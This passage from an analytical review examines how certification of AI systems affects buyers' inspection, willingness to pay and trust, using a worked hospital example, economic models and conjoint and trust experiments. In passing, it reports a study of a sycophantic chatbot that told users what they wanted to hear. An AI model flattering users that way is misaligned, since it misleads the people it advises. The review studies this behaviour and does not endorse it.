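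### A worked example

In this invented example, with figures in thousands of pounds, a hospital is considering an AI system that may be good or bad. A good one is worth 100 to the hospital, net of the list price, and a bad one costs it 200. Inspection costs 40 and always reveals whether the system is good.

Let p be the probability that the system is good. The hospital can buy the system unseen, inspect it and buy only if it is good, or walk away. The expected values are:

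Buy unseen: 100p − 200(1 − p)

Inspect first: 100p − 40

Walk away: 0

Inspection beats buying unseen if 200(1 − p) is more than 40, or p is below 0.8. It beats walking away if 100p is more than 40, or p is above 0.4. The hospital therefore inspects only when p is between 0.4 and 0.8.

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, give a general formula for what it is worth to learn the truth:

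q = 2 · min{(1 − t)μ, t(1 − μ)}

Here μ is the probability that the product is good, and t is the lowest probability at which the buyer would buy without inspecting. For the hospital, t is 2/3, and the formula in monetary terms is min{100p, 200(1 − p)}. The value is highest when the hospital is undecided and falls as it becomes more confident in either direction.

Suppose 60% of systems on the market are good. Sellers of good systems obtain a certificate with probability 0.9, and sellers of bad ones with probability 0.3. Out of 100 offers, 54 are good and certified, and 12 are bad and certified. A certified system is therefore good with probability 54/66, or 0.82. The table also shows the same certificate in a market where only 20% of systems are good.

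| Offer | Probability of a good system | Buy unseen | Inspect first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% good, no certificates exist | 0.60 | −20 | 20 | Inspect |
| 60% good, certified | 0.82 | 45.5 | 41.8 | Buy unseen |
| 60% good, not certified | 0.18 | −147.1 | −22.4 | Walk away |
| 20% good, no certificates exist | 0.20 | −140 | −20 | Walk away |
| 20% good, certified | 0.43 | −71.4 | 2.9 | Inspect |
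| 20% good, not certified | 0.03 | −189.7 | −36.6 | Walk away |

Where 60% of systems are good, the hospital relies on the certificate instead of inspecting. Its expected gain per offer rises from 20 to 30 (0.66 × 45.5), mostly because it no longer pays for inspections. But it now buys a bad system in 12% of offers, whereas before certificates it bought none. It also turns away the 6% of offers that are good but uncertified.

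The 200 cost of a bad system includes only the hospital's own losses. Patients may also suffer harm that the hospital never pays for. If this harm exceeds about 83 per bad system, it outweighs the hospital's extra gain of 10 per offer (10/0.12 = 83). Society might still do better to keep the certificate and also require hospitals to inspect certified systems. That would keep out every bad system but reduce the hospital's gain from 30 to 27.6 per offer, so it is worthwhile once the harm to patients exceeds 20 per bad system (2.4/0.12).

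A slightly weaker certificate would also keep the bad systems out. If sellers of bad systems obtained it with probability 0.36 instead of 0.3, a certified system would be good with probability 0.79, and the hospital would inspect again. The hospital would gain 26.6 per offer, still more than without certificates, because it could skip the uncertified offers. Improving a certificate can therefore increase the number of bad systems in use, if the improvement is just enough for buyers to stop inspecting.

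Inspection also becomes worthwhile again if certified systems cost more than 20 above the list price, because the hospital then has more to lose by buying a bad one (0.18 × 220 ≈ 40). Buyers who pay a certification premium may therefore inspect more than those who get the certificate free. If the premium exceeds about 15, the hospital is worse off than if certificates did not exist. It cannot avoid this by buying uncertified systems, because most of those are now bad.

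Where only 20% of systems are good, the same certificate prompts inspection. Without it, the hospital would not spend 40 to examine a system that is probably bad. The certificate raises the chance that the system is good to 43%, which makes inspection barely worth its cost. The hospital then buys a good system in 18% of offers and never buys a bad one.

### What the example assumes

This second result depends on how accurate inspection is. Suppose inspection misses one bad system in five. In the market where 20% of systems are good, the hospital then expects to lose 20 by inspecting a certified system, so it neither inspects nor buys, just as it would without the certificate. In the market where 60% are good, the certificate still replaces inspection, because the hospital inspects when there are no certificates and stops once they exist.

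In the example, the certification body and the hospital also look for the same thing, but in practice they often look for different things. Suppose a system is good only if it is both secure and accurate, and the hospital can test accuracy but not security. Half of all systems are secure and 60% are accurate, independently of each other. Without a certificate, the accuracy test is not worth running, because a system that passes still has only a 50% chance of being secure, and buying it would lose 50 on average. If a certificate guarantees security, the test is worth running, because it yields 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20. A certificate is most likely to prompt testing when it covers something the buyer cannot check and leaves the buyer to examine the rest. An AIUC-1 certificate could have this effect for a hospital that can count errors on its own scans but has nobody who can test an agent's security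 by attacking it.

The example also assumes that buyers know the certification rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and that the rates stay fixed even though sellers pay the certifiers. A buyer who thinks bad sellers almost never get certified will stop inspecting too soon.

Sellers may also react to what buyers do. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, a seller decides how much evidence to publish, and better evidence costs more. Buyers may then check for themselves. If checking becomes cheaper, the seller may publish less and leave the checking to buyers. At some cost levels, buyers then check more often but still end up worse informed. A programme that gave hospitals cheap testing tools could thus lead sellers to drop a demanding certificate, and the outcome would look like a success in a study that counted only inspections.

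Some laboratory evidence supports the prediction that buyers will avoid uncertified products. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), participants bought from two competing sellers who could sometimes disclose a certificate. When the products were of lower quality and neither seller disclosed a certificate, participants bought less than when no certification existed. With higher-quality products, they bought more than 90% of the time regardless. The experiment does not show whether buyers would have inspected more.

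To test the worked example in real procurement, researchers would have to record how good the buyer thought each system was before seeing the certificate, and which tests the buyer then ran. The records would have to include rejected offers, because a study of completed purchases alone would miss most of the offers that buyers would have dropped without the certificate, where it is supposed to prompt inspection. A better design would show evaluators the same offers with and without a certificate. The theory predicts that the certificate would lead them to run fewer tests on systems they already thought likely to be good, and more on systems they were about to reject.

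### Tests that come in small amounts

Inspection in the worked example is all or nothing, but a hospital can often choose how many past scans to run. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) analyses people who receive free public information and then buy as much private information as they want. If nobody cares what the others do, each unit of public information displaces exactly one unit of private information, because people buy until they reach the same level of certainty they would have reached without the public information.

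Suppose a hospital would have tested 1,000 scans, and a certifier's published results are as informative as 400 of them. By this logic the hospital tests only 600 and saves the cost of the other 400. This displacement does no harm, because the hospital knows as much as it would have without the certificate. By contrast, the hospital in the worked example could not buy a smaller inspection, so it went from certainty to 82%.

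The conclusion depends on how many of the hospital's own scans the certifier's results can replace. If the certifier tested the system on very different patients, its 400 scans may replace only 50 of the hospital's. A management-system certificate that reports no error rate may replace none. In either case, a hospital that still cuts its own test by 400 scans ends up knowing less about the system than it would have without the certificate.

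Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, found that free information can also encourage people to buy more information. They asked 156 students in Guatemala and the United States to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Of the jar's 100 balls, 60 matched its colour. Each student saw four randomly drawn balls free and could pay to see up to five more. In some rounds students saw all the free balls before deciding how many to buy, and in others they saw some or all of them afterwards.

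Among students who had equally strong reasons to favour one colour, with a probability of about 69%, 53.5% bought at least one ball when two more free balls were still to come, compared with 34.5% when no more were coming. In a version where the same students faced both situations, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. This is because one or two extra balls could not change the best guess on their own, so buying so few was pointless. With two free balls on the way, even one purchase could change it. Students who had no reason to favour either colour did the opposite and bought less when they expected free balls later.

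Similarly, a hospital that leans towards a purchase might skip a 20-scan trial as too small to change its mind, but run the trial if an audit report is due before it signs the contract. So the effect of a certificate may depend on whether the buyer has it at the start or expects it later. Guessing about coloured balls is very different from procurement, though, and the extra information the students bought did not make their guesses more accurate. The students also bought more information than the theory predicted, which suggests that real buyers may keep testing somewhat longer than a model implies.

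Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* also finds both effects for financial markets. As public information improves, traders' demand for private information first rises and then falls. If procurement worked the same way, a weak certificate could prompt testing and a strong one could end it. An average effect over many kinds of certificate would then be hard to interpret.

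### Buyers who want to choose what others choose

A bank's risk officer may find it easier to defend a system that other banks also use. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows how a motive to match others changes the way people use evidence. In the model, everyone wants to act correctly and to act like everyone else. The weight people put on matching others is r, a number between 0 and 1. Each person sees a public signal with precision α and a private signal with precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error.

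Someone who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). Morris and Shin show that people actually give it this weight:

α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, the public signal gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. This is rational for each person because only the public signal has been seen by everyone else too. But any error in it affects everyone's decision at once. In procurement, the certificate is the public signal and the buyer's own test is the private one. Banks that want to match each other would give the certificate too much weight, even if they knew exactly how reliable it was.

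People in this model get their private signals free, so it describes how they use evidence rather than how much testing they do. Morris and Shin add in their conclusion that people would have less reason to acquire private information if it were costly. *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) studies that decision. According to Ui, it finds that public information crowds out more private information when people want to act alike. In Ui's own model, more public information reduces the total amount of information if and only if people have this motive. If hospitals had it, a certificate worth 400 scans would lead a hospital to drop more than 400 of its own.

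Economists disagree about how often more public information does harm. In Morris and Shin's model it does so only if r is above 0.5 and the following condition is met:

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

The right-hand side has a minimum of 8, at r = 0.75, so the private signal must be more than eight times as precise as the public one, which many economists would think unusual. In a reply whose title also begins *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2005) argued that the model favours transparency. Colombo and Femminis (2011), in *The Welfare Implications of Costly Information Provision*, add that public information saves many people the expense of finding out the same thing. They conclude that when people want to act alike, more public information is almost always better, unless it costs much more to produce than private information.

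For AI certificates, the answer probably depends on which property is being assessed. A hospital's test on its own patients could easily be more than eight times as precise about the error rate as a certificate for management procedures. For resistance to prompt injection, the certifier may well know more than the hospital, and if so, the harmful case does not arise.

All of this assumes that buyers want to match each other and face the same underlying question. Hospitals with different patients do not quite fit, because the right choice for one may be wrong for another. Researchers could study whether buyers test a certified system less when their peers have just bought it but have no results yet. If the peers already had results, buyers might test less because they had heard that the system worked well.

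### Free-riding on other buyers' tests

If buyers share their results, each has a reason to wait for someone else to test. Suppose two hospitals share test results in the market where 60% of systems are good and no certificates exist. A hospital that tests gains 20. A hospital that waits gains 60 if the other tests, because it learns the result for free, and 0 otherwise. If they decide simultaneously and independently, and both follow the same strategy, each tests with probability 1/3. There is then a 44% chance that neither tests and both walk away from a system that is probably good. Each hospital's expected gain is 20, the same as without sharing.

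The chance that nobody tests rises with the number of buyers. With 66 buyers, the number of hospital trusts in the NHS chest-imaging programme, it reaches 66%. This calculation assumes that the trusts don't coordinate, whereas the actual programme organised them into networks.

An agreement to share the cost solves the problem and can also restore inspection that a certificate has displaced. In the worked example, inspecting a certified system is worth 36.4 to a hospital, so it will not pay 40 to do so alone. Two hospitals together gain 72.7 from one inspection and would be willing to split the cost. A purchasing framework could therefore commission one inspection of each certified system for all its members.

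A certificate is another way for buyers to share a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends outside audits partly so that companies and government agencies do not each have to try to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves. A shared result is less useful to a hospital with unusual patients, but such a hospital also has less reason to free-ride on other buyers' tests.

Less testing does not always leave buyers worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that wider sharing can leave buyers less well informed overall and still benefit every type of buyer. A study of free-riding should therefore record how much buyers spent and how well their systems performed, as well as how many tests they ran. It could use data on when buyers in a framework shared test results. If free-riding is common, buyers should test less after another buyer shares a result, and larger groups should wait longer for their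 first result.

### Liability cover as a motive

Buyers may want a certificate because it protects them if something goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit can document that a company followed recognised, independent practices when it decided to deploy a system, and that AI developers might use this as evidence in court. A hospital manager could see the same advantage in a supplier's certificate. The paper does not measure how courts respond to such evidence or how many buyers want certificates for this reason.

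In the worked example, this motive alone could end inspection. Suppose every seller holds the certificate, so that it provides no information, and 60% of systems are good. The hospital would normally inspect and expect to gain 20. But suppose the certificate also shifts part of the loss from a bad system to someone else, such as an insurer or an injured patient whose claim fails. If the hospital bears less than 100 of the 200 loss, it does better to buy without inspecting. For example, if it bears 80, it expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 by buying unseen, compared with 20 by inspecting.

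The informative certificate in the market where 20% of systems are good could fail in the same way. It prompted inspection because the hospital stood to lose 200 on a bad system. If the hospital bears less than 70 of that loss, it will buy certified systems without inspecting them, even though 57% are bad. The same certificate can therefore prompt inspection or replace it, depending partly on the rules about who pays for the loss.

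These results assume that a certificate alone protects the buyer. In practice, the protection has to come from a contract, a court or a regulator. If a court protected only buyers who had also tested the system locally, liability would encourage inspection. A buyer who wants protection has little reason to prefer a strict certification body to a lenient one if their certificates give equal protection.

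Insurers could reduce the problem by examining systems themselves. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms can show that they have preserved human skills as AI improves, treats the insurer as an audience that can inspect a firm directly. If clients learn some of what the insurer finds, the firm's own signal becomes cheaper and more precise, but also less necessary. An AI seller's insurance terms could similarly inform a hospital that can see them, making a separate certificate redundant.

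Researchers could test whether buyers want a certificate for information or for protection from blame by checking what they do with it. A buyer who wants information would probably read the scope statement and the audit report, while one who wants protection needs only a copy on file. Records from the portals where sellers share their reports would show how many buyers downloaded them before signing. A change in the law would be an even better test. If a new rule protected buyers of certified systems and they soon did less local testing, though the certificate's requirements had not changed, the protection would be the likely cause.

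## Choice experiments with buyers of certified software and AI

No published experiment appears to have asked organisational buyers of AI to choose between certified and uncertified systems. In the closest evidence, people who select software suppliers for companies gave a certificate almost as much weight as a history of working with the supplier. The experiments on AI certificates used patients, consumers and other users, who do not sign procurement contracts.

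### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment tests how much certificates matter to purchasing managers by making them choose between offers, because managers who are asked directly can say that certificates matter without giving anything up. Participants see two invented offers, described by a short list of attributes such as price, experience and certification, and pick one. A computer sets the attributes at random, and each participant repeats the task with new offers.

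Suppose 50 hospital managers each compare four pairs of AI tools. A computer randomly assigns certificates to half of the 400 offers, so the certified tools are on average no cheaper or better than the others. The managers pick 120 of the 200 certified tools (60%) and 80 of the 200 uncertified ones (40%). The certificate itself therefore explains the gap of 20 percentage points, which researchers call the average marginal component effect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses this measure in a study of hiring systems that shows applicants six attributes, including an independent bias audit.

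Other studies fit a logistic model to the choices:

log(φ / (1 − φ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here φ is the probability that a participant chooses the offer. Each x is 1 if the offer has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and each β is the weight of that feature. In the example, the odds of choosing a certified tool are 120 to 80, or 1.5, and the odds for an uncertified one are 80 to 120, or 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25, and its natural logarithm, 0.81, is the certificate's β. The managers chose certified tools 1.5 times as often as uncertified ones, although the odds ratio is easy to misread as 2.25 times as often.

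If the offers also state prices, researchers can use the model to estimate willingness to pay. For example, if an extra £10,000 lowers the log-odds by 0.2, a certificate with a β of 0.81 offsets a price about £40,000 higher.

### Choosing a software supplier

*Certification of Open Source Software Compliance* (2026), published in the *Information Systems Journal* in May, applies this method to ISO/IEC 5230. Open-source software is code that anyone may use on the terms of its licence, and a company that breaks those terms risks a lawsuit. The standard describes the processes a company needs to comply with these licences, such as a written policy and an inventory of open-source components. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company works rather than how well a product performs. Suppliers can bring in an auditor or certify themselves. The standard's web page, OpenChain Project's *OpenChain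 ISO/IEC 5230:2020*, recommends self-certification, in which the supplier answers yes-or-no questions.

*Firm Compliance and Governance of Open Source Software Activities* (Wissel, 2024) gives the coefficients from an earlier version of the study, and the published ones may differ slightly. All 105 participants had some experience buying software. Two-thirds worked in Germany, and nearly half worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees. Wissel recruited 73 of them on LinkedIn and most of the rest through mailing lists, including the OpenChain Project's. More than half already knew of ISO/IEC 5230, which was less than three years old, and on average participants rated legal issues as a slightly larger part of their work than procurement. Ordinary software buyers probably care less about licence compliance than this group did.

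Participants imagined that negotiations had left two suppliers, whose offers were identical in technical fit, delivery time and contract terms. They chose one supplier or neither. Each of the 105 participants made 16 such choices, 13 with random pairs of offers and three with fixed pairs. The random pairs produced 2,730 decisions to accept or reject an offer (13 pairs × 2 offers × 105 participants). A model built from the random pairs correctly predicted 68.1% of choices in the fixed pairs, compared with about a third for guessing among the three options.

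The table compares each level with the lowest one, meaning no experience, no certificate and so on, or below-average cost.

| Attribute | Level | Log-odds (β) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | Extensive | 2.60 | 13.5 |
| | Little | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Previous collaboration | Regular | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| | Infrequent | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Certification | By a third party | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| | Self-certification | 0.90 | 2.5 |
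| Customer recommendations | Numerous | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| | Few | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Total cost of ownership | Above average | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| | Average | −0.11 | 0.90 |

All these effects except that of average cost are statistically significant. Wissel also converts them into shares of the decision: 37% for experience, 20% for collaboration, 18% for certification, 13% for recommendations and 11% for cost. These shares depend on the levels the experiment offered for each attribute. If cost had ranged from half the average to double the average, its share would probably have been much larger.

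The model, with its constant of −3.476, gives the probability that a typical participant would choose a given supplier. For a supplier with little experience, infrequent collaboration, few recommendations and average cost, the probability is 17% without a certificate, 33% with self-certification and 42% with third-party certification. If the same supplier had extensive experience, the probabilities would be 49%, 70% and 77%. The certificate therefore has a large effect, but participants would still choose the experienced supplier without a certificate more often than the inexperienced one with third-party certification.

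The dissertation's coefficients give an odds ratio of e^(1.27 − 0.90), or about 1.45, for choosing suppliers with third-party certification over self-certified ones. The abstract states that participants chose third-party-certified suppliers about 2.5 times more often, but 2.5 is the odds ratio between self-certification and no certificate. Most of the benefit came from having any certificate, and third-party auditing added a smaller amount.

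### Awareness, risk and disagreement among buyers

Participants who had heard of ISO/IEC 5230 gave self-certification much more weight than those who had not (odds ratios of 3.3 and 1.8). They also gave third-party certification more weight (4.2 and 3.1), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Wissel explains that people who know the standard also know that honest self-certification can take several employees weeks or months. That would satisfy Spence's condition if careless suppliers could not get the same badge with much less work, but they may only have to tick "yes" and upload some documents. The IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, calls the term "just an attractive catchphrase with no substance" in *self certification is not a real thing*, though it has an interest in outside audits. The awareness effect may also be due to recruitment, because some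 of the participants who knew the standard came from the mailing list of a project that recommends self-certification.

Perceived risk had the opposite pattern. Participants rated the risk of buying open-source software from 1 to 5, and each extra point raised the log-odds for third-party certification by 0.415. The standard error was 0.211, so the true slope could be close to zero. The estimated odds ratio for third-party certification was 1.9 for a buyer who saw almost no risk and 4.4 for one in the middle of the scale. The effect of self-certification did not clearly change with perceived risk.

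Worried buyers may want a certificate for the information it provides or for protection from blame. Wissel suggests that they can use an auditor's certificate to justify their choice to colleagues if something goes wrong. In her separate interviews with certified companies and certifiers, one person said that certification gives the certificate's holder similar reassurance: "If something happens now, we have fulfilled our duty." The experiment cannot distinguish the buyers' two motives, because both lead to the same choice.

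The journal article presents both effects as confirmed hypotheses. Two of the dissertation's six hypotheses failed, namely that awareness would strengthen the effect of third-party certification and that risk would weaken the effect of self-certification. The article's abstract mentions only the other four. The two supported interactions are also only just significant, so another sample might not reproduce them.

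The averages also don't show how much buyers differed. When Wissel grouped 104 participants by their preferences, certification accounted for about a third of the decision for 39 of them and only 11–13% for the other 65. The 39 tended to see more risk in open-source purchases. Whether a seller's certificate decides a contract or barely affects it could therefore depend on who is in charge of the purchase.

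### What users want from an AI certificate

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 participants in Germany, using high-risk and low-risk applications. The certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy participants found a system. How often the certifier repeated its checks and which criteria it used had moderate effects. The participants were users of AI rather than purchasers, and the abstract does not report whether they would buy the systems.

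For high-risk uses, participants trusted certification of the application more than certification of the development process or the management system. For low-risk uses, they trusted management-system certification most. If hospital buyers think the same way, a triage tool would gain more from a product-level certificate than from certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, while an office assistant might gain more from ISO/IEC 42001.

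Self-certification had a negligible effect in this study but a substantial effect on software buyers. Unfamiliarity with the standard cannot fully explain the difference, because even software buyers who had never heard of ISO/IEC 5230 gave self-certification some weight. Buyers may think it safer to take a supplier's word on licence compliance than on the behaviour of an AI system. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a buyer might have little trust in a self-certified supplier but still prefer it to one with no certification.

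Several other studies support the finding about the certifying organisation. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification seals, although they understood these least. According to Blösser and Weihrauch, consumers approve most of governments as AI certifiers, followed by non-profit bodies and then for-profit firms.

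*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* estimates how approval and certification affect American patients' choices of medical AI. Approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator, and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group, each raised the probability of choosing a medical AI by 11.1 percentage points. Certification by a local hospital added only 7.8 points, although a local hospital is better placed to test the system on similar patients. Telling respondents that the developer had trained the system on data representative of the US population added 11.9 points, compared with telling them nothing about the data.

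A for-profit start-up such as AIUC might therefore gain more from its partnership with the accountants' institute than from harder tests. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from patients and consumers. A bank's security team can read an audit report and judge the tests, which most patients cannot. The ISO/IEC 5230 experiment does not show whether the certifier's identity matters to buyers, because its offers mentioned only "a third party".

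### Calm and turbulent markets

*For B2B companies, certifications lose their power in turbulent times like these* (Trellis, 2026) advises companies that sell to other businesses to rely less on environmental certificates when markets are unstable. The advice is based mainly on *When being green is not enough* (Aksoy and Schnellbächer, 2025), which reports an experiment about green technology with 655 German professionals who had been responsible for a budget for at least a year.

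Each participant read one offer, such as rubbish bins that report when they are full. A control group saw only the description. The others also saw two sentences stressing either cost savings, an ISO 14067 certificate for carbon emissions, or protection against environmental and regulatory risk. Participants then rated their willingness to buy, which averaged 3.75 in the control group, 4.00 with the risk message, 4.29 with the certificate and 4.45 with the savings. The certificate's gain of 0.54 is about a third of a standard deviation. Part of it may come from another claim in the same message, that the technology would show stakeholders the buyer's commitment to sustainability.

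To study turbulence, Aksoy and Schnellbächer divided participants by how unpredictable they considered their own company's market.

| Message | Calm market | Turbulent market |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.42 | 4.08 |
| Certificate | 4.27 | 4.33 |
| Risk protection | 3.55 | 4.46 |

Trellis reports that the certificate's effect was statistically significant in calm markets but not in turbulent ones. Participants in turbulent markets were just as willing to buy the certified product as those in calm markets. The certificate's effect was smaller because they were more willing to buy the product without any message. A seller who read only the headline result might drop a certificate that its customers still like.

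It is uncertain whether market turbulence weakens the certificate's effect. The certificate added 0.85 in calm markets and 0.25 in turbulent ones, a difference of 0.60. Aksoy and Schnellbächer tested the effect in each group separately but did not test the difference between them. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the overall standard deviation of 1.6 gives the difference a standard error of about 0.37, so chance could explain it. Turbulence was also not randomly assigned. Participants reported it themselves after reading the offer, and companies in turbulent markets may differ from the others in size or industry.

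Trellis also cites interviews by Bonney, Beeler and Chaker, in which buyers said that purchasing had become more formal since the pandemic and that they more strongly preferred existing suppliers. That formality could make certificates more important if buyers start requiring them before they will consider a supplier. The turbulence result has not yet been repeated with software, so it is a weak basis for AI sellers' plans.

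### What purchasing managers would pay

*Purchasing Managers' Willingness to Pay for Attributes that Constitute Sustainability* (Goebel, Reuter and colleagues, 2018), an older study also outside AI, estimates how much buyers would pay for independent assurance. It used a conjoint experiment with 59 purchasing managers at multinational companies in Germany. Suppliers could offer different kinds of evidence that they respected human rights, labour standards, the environment and anti-corruption rules. The evidence ranged from a contract clause, the weakest kind, to "accreditation", the strongest, which meant certificates from independent agencies or unannounced site visits.

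By Wissel's account, managers would pay 2.59% more for external accreditation than for a signed promise, or £25,900 more on a £1 million contract. The premium is modest, but these managers often earn bonuses for cutting purchasing costs, so paying anything extra may go against their own interests. They would pay more for social than for environmental compliance. They would also pay extra for manuals that demonstrated compliance, which Goebel and colleagues call one of their most surprising findings. A manual is the supplier's own document, so this result resembles the software buyers' regard for self-certification.

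What the managers would pay did not depend on their experience, their gender or whether their company belonged to the UN initiative behind the standards. Managers who put more value on their own success, or who worked in organisations with a strong culture of obedience, would pay less. An AI seller might therefore get a different price for the same certificate from two similar banks. The 2.59% figure is a poor forecast for AI, because an AI failure may harm the buyer far more than embarrassment over a supplier's conduct would.

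### From stated choices to contracts

Participants in these experiments did not spend real money. The ISO/IEC 5230 study described cost only as "below average", "average" or "above average", which could mean a difference of 5% or 50%. Its coefficients suggest that third-party certification more than makes up for above-average cost, but they do not show how many euros certification is worth. Goebel and colleagues avoid this problem by including prices. They point out that forced trade-offs make it harder for managers to give answers that merely look good, though the managers still did not have to justify the extra spending to a finance director.

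Participants also saw only five facts about each supplier, one of which was certification. Half of them took 12 seconds or less over the later choices. In a real bid of several hundred pages, evaluators must also consider demonstrations, reference calls and security reviews, and some may never notice the certificate. Wissel cites a study by Lang and colleagues in which certification ranked only eighth among 13 criteria for choosing a cloud provider.

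A certificate may matter less for existing suppliers, which have advantages that the experiment left out, such as the cost of moving data and retraining staff. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found that certificates did not increase registrations on sites that visitors already trusted enough. The main ISO/IEC 5230 model, however, assumes that a certificate adds the same log-odds for a new supplier as for a long-standing partner. The dissertation also appears to swap the explanatory notes for experience and collaboration. If participants saw the swapped notes, the weights for those two attributes are hard to tell apart.

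Most large purchases involve a committee. Aksoy and Schnellbächer accept that their results may apply better to single decision-makers and small investments, since companies often take weeks or months to decide. A certificate could matter less to a committee if most members care little about it, or more if a lawyer or security officer refuses to approve an uncertified supplier.

The ISO/IEC 5230 study also covers only the choice between two finalists, so it misses any effect that certificates have as an entry requirement.

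For AI, the largest omission from these experiments is technical quality. The software buyers assumed that both products fitted their needs equally well, so their choices cannot show how much they value a certificate relative to a lower error rate. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of choice experiments, found that effectiveness is generally a key influence on preferences, especially in clinical settings. None of the buyer experiments asked participants which tests they would run before signing, so the results don't show how certificates affect buyers' vigilance.

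A better experiment would show AI buyers a price in pounds, a measured error rate and a named certificate, then ask them to choose a product and plan their own tests. Researchers could also study real purchases. *What Influences Choice of Business-to-Business Connectivity Platforms?* applies conjoint analysis to the decisions of 282 firms that had recently chosen an e-invoicing platform. Ease of use and the number of partners a firm could reach dominated those decisions, but certification was not among the nine features studied. Buyers bear the consequences of real purchases, but sellers don't receive certificates at random, so a seller's size or quality could again explain the result.

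## Experiments on whether certification lowers scrutiny

In an experiment with users, people said they were slightly less vigilant about an AI system when they knew it was certified, at least until they had used it. Researchers have yet to test whether a certificate leads professional buyers to examine a system less before signing a contract.

### Trust, vigilance, reliance and accuracy

Most of these experiments measure trust, vigilance, reliance or accuracy, and a certificate can change one of them without changing the others. Suppose a radiologist uses a certified tool that flags suspicious scans. Trust is her belief that the tool will do its job. Vigilance is how alert she thinks she must be to its mistakes. Reliance is what she does with its advice, such as whether she changes her diagnosis to match. Accuracy is how often her final diagnosis is right. Researchers usually measure trust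 and vigilance with questionnaires, and reliance and accuracy by recording decisions.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) explains that, in theory, people who overestimate a system watch it less closely. But what people say about a system can change while their behaviour stays much the same. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with warnings on a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The more explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A certificate might likewise improve a buyer's opinion of a system without changing the buyer's test plan.

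### A certified system that makes mistakes

The vigilance finding comes from Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer (2026), who had 644 people identify bacterial infestations with the help of an AI system. The researchers varied whether the system was certified and how reliable it was. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the AI consulting firm OwnYourAI, reports that trust before use averaged 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Vigilance averaged 3.67 for certified systems and 3.87 for uncertified ones. The summary is promotional and gives no standard deviations, so its figures are worth checking against the paper if exact results are needed.

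Once participants had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of their trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. But an unreliable system fell further short of participants' expectations if it was certified, and this lowered their trust in it.

Piloting a system before signing may therefore correct a false impression left by the certificate. But buyers decide whether to run a pilot before they have any experience of the system, which is when the certificate affected vigilance. Experience also helps only if people find out about the errors, and a hospital may not learn of a missed tumour for a year.

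The summary also reports that certification helped people follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often, and calls this more appropriate reliance. The measure was "relative AI reliance", which researchers usually calculate as the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those where they start out wrong and the AI is right. Because it leaves out cases where the AI is wrong, it can rise while decisions get worse.

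OwnYourAI does not report how often participants followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the certificate improved their decisions. Suppose a participant using an unreliable system starts out wrong on 10 images where the AI is right, and right on 30 images where the AI is wrong. Without a certificate, the participant switches to the AI's answer on 6 of the 10 and 6 of the 30. With a certificate, the participant switches on 8 of the 10 and 15 of the 30. Relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 80%, but the participant gets seven fewer images right.

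### Labels that raised trust

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found much larger effects on trust. Participants read about invented AI systems, some with a certification label for "trustworthy AI", and rated them on seven-point scales. Nobody used a system.

The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, who imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with an AI system. The label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use it by 1.10. In the second experiment, with 232 participants, a simple label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points. A label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, but no test results, raised it by 2.63.

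The third experiment had 846 participants from a sample designed to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two systems. For half the participants, one system had the detailed label, and for the others neither did.

| System rated | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| First system, with label | 5.06 | 4.04 |
| First system, without label | 4.27 | 3.40 |
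| Second system (never labelled), when the first had a label | 3.92 | 3.03 |
| Second system (never labelled), when neither had a label | 4.21 | 3.32 |

A label on one system therefore lowered trust in another that lacked it. If buyers react the same way, a start-up could lose business when a large competitor becomes certified, even if its own product hasn't changed. The effect is probably smaller in a real tender, where an uncertified seller may not mention certification. Participants in the experiment read that some AI systems have a certification label and that the second system "has not received" one.

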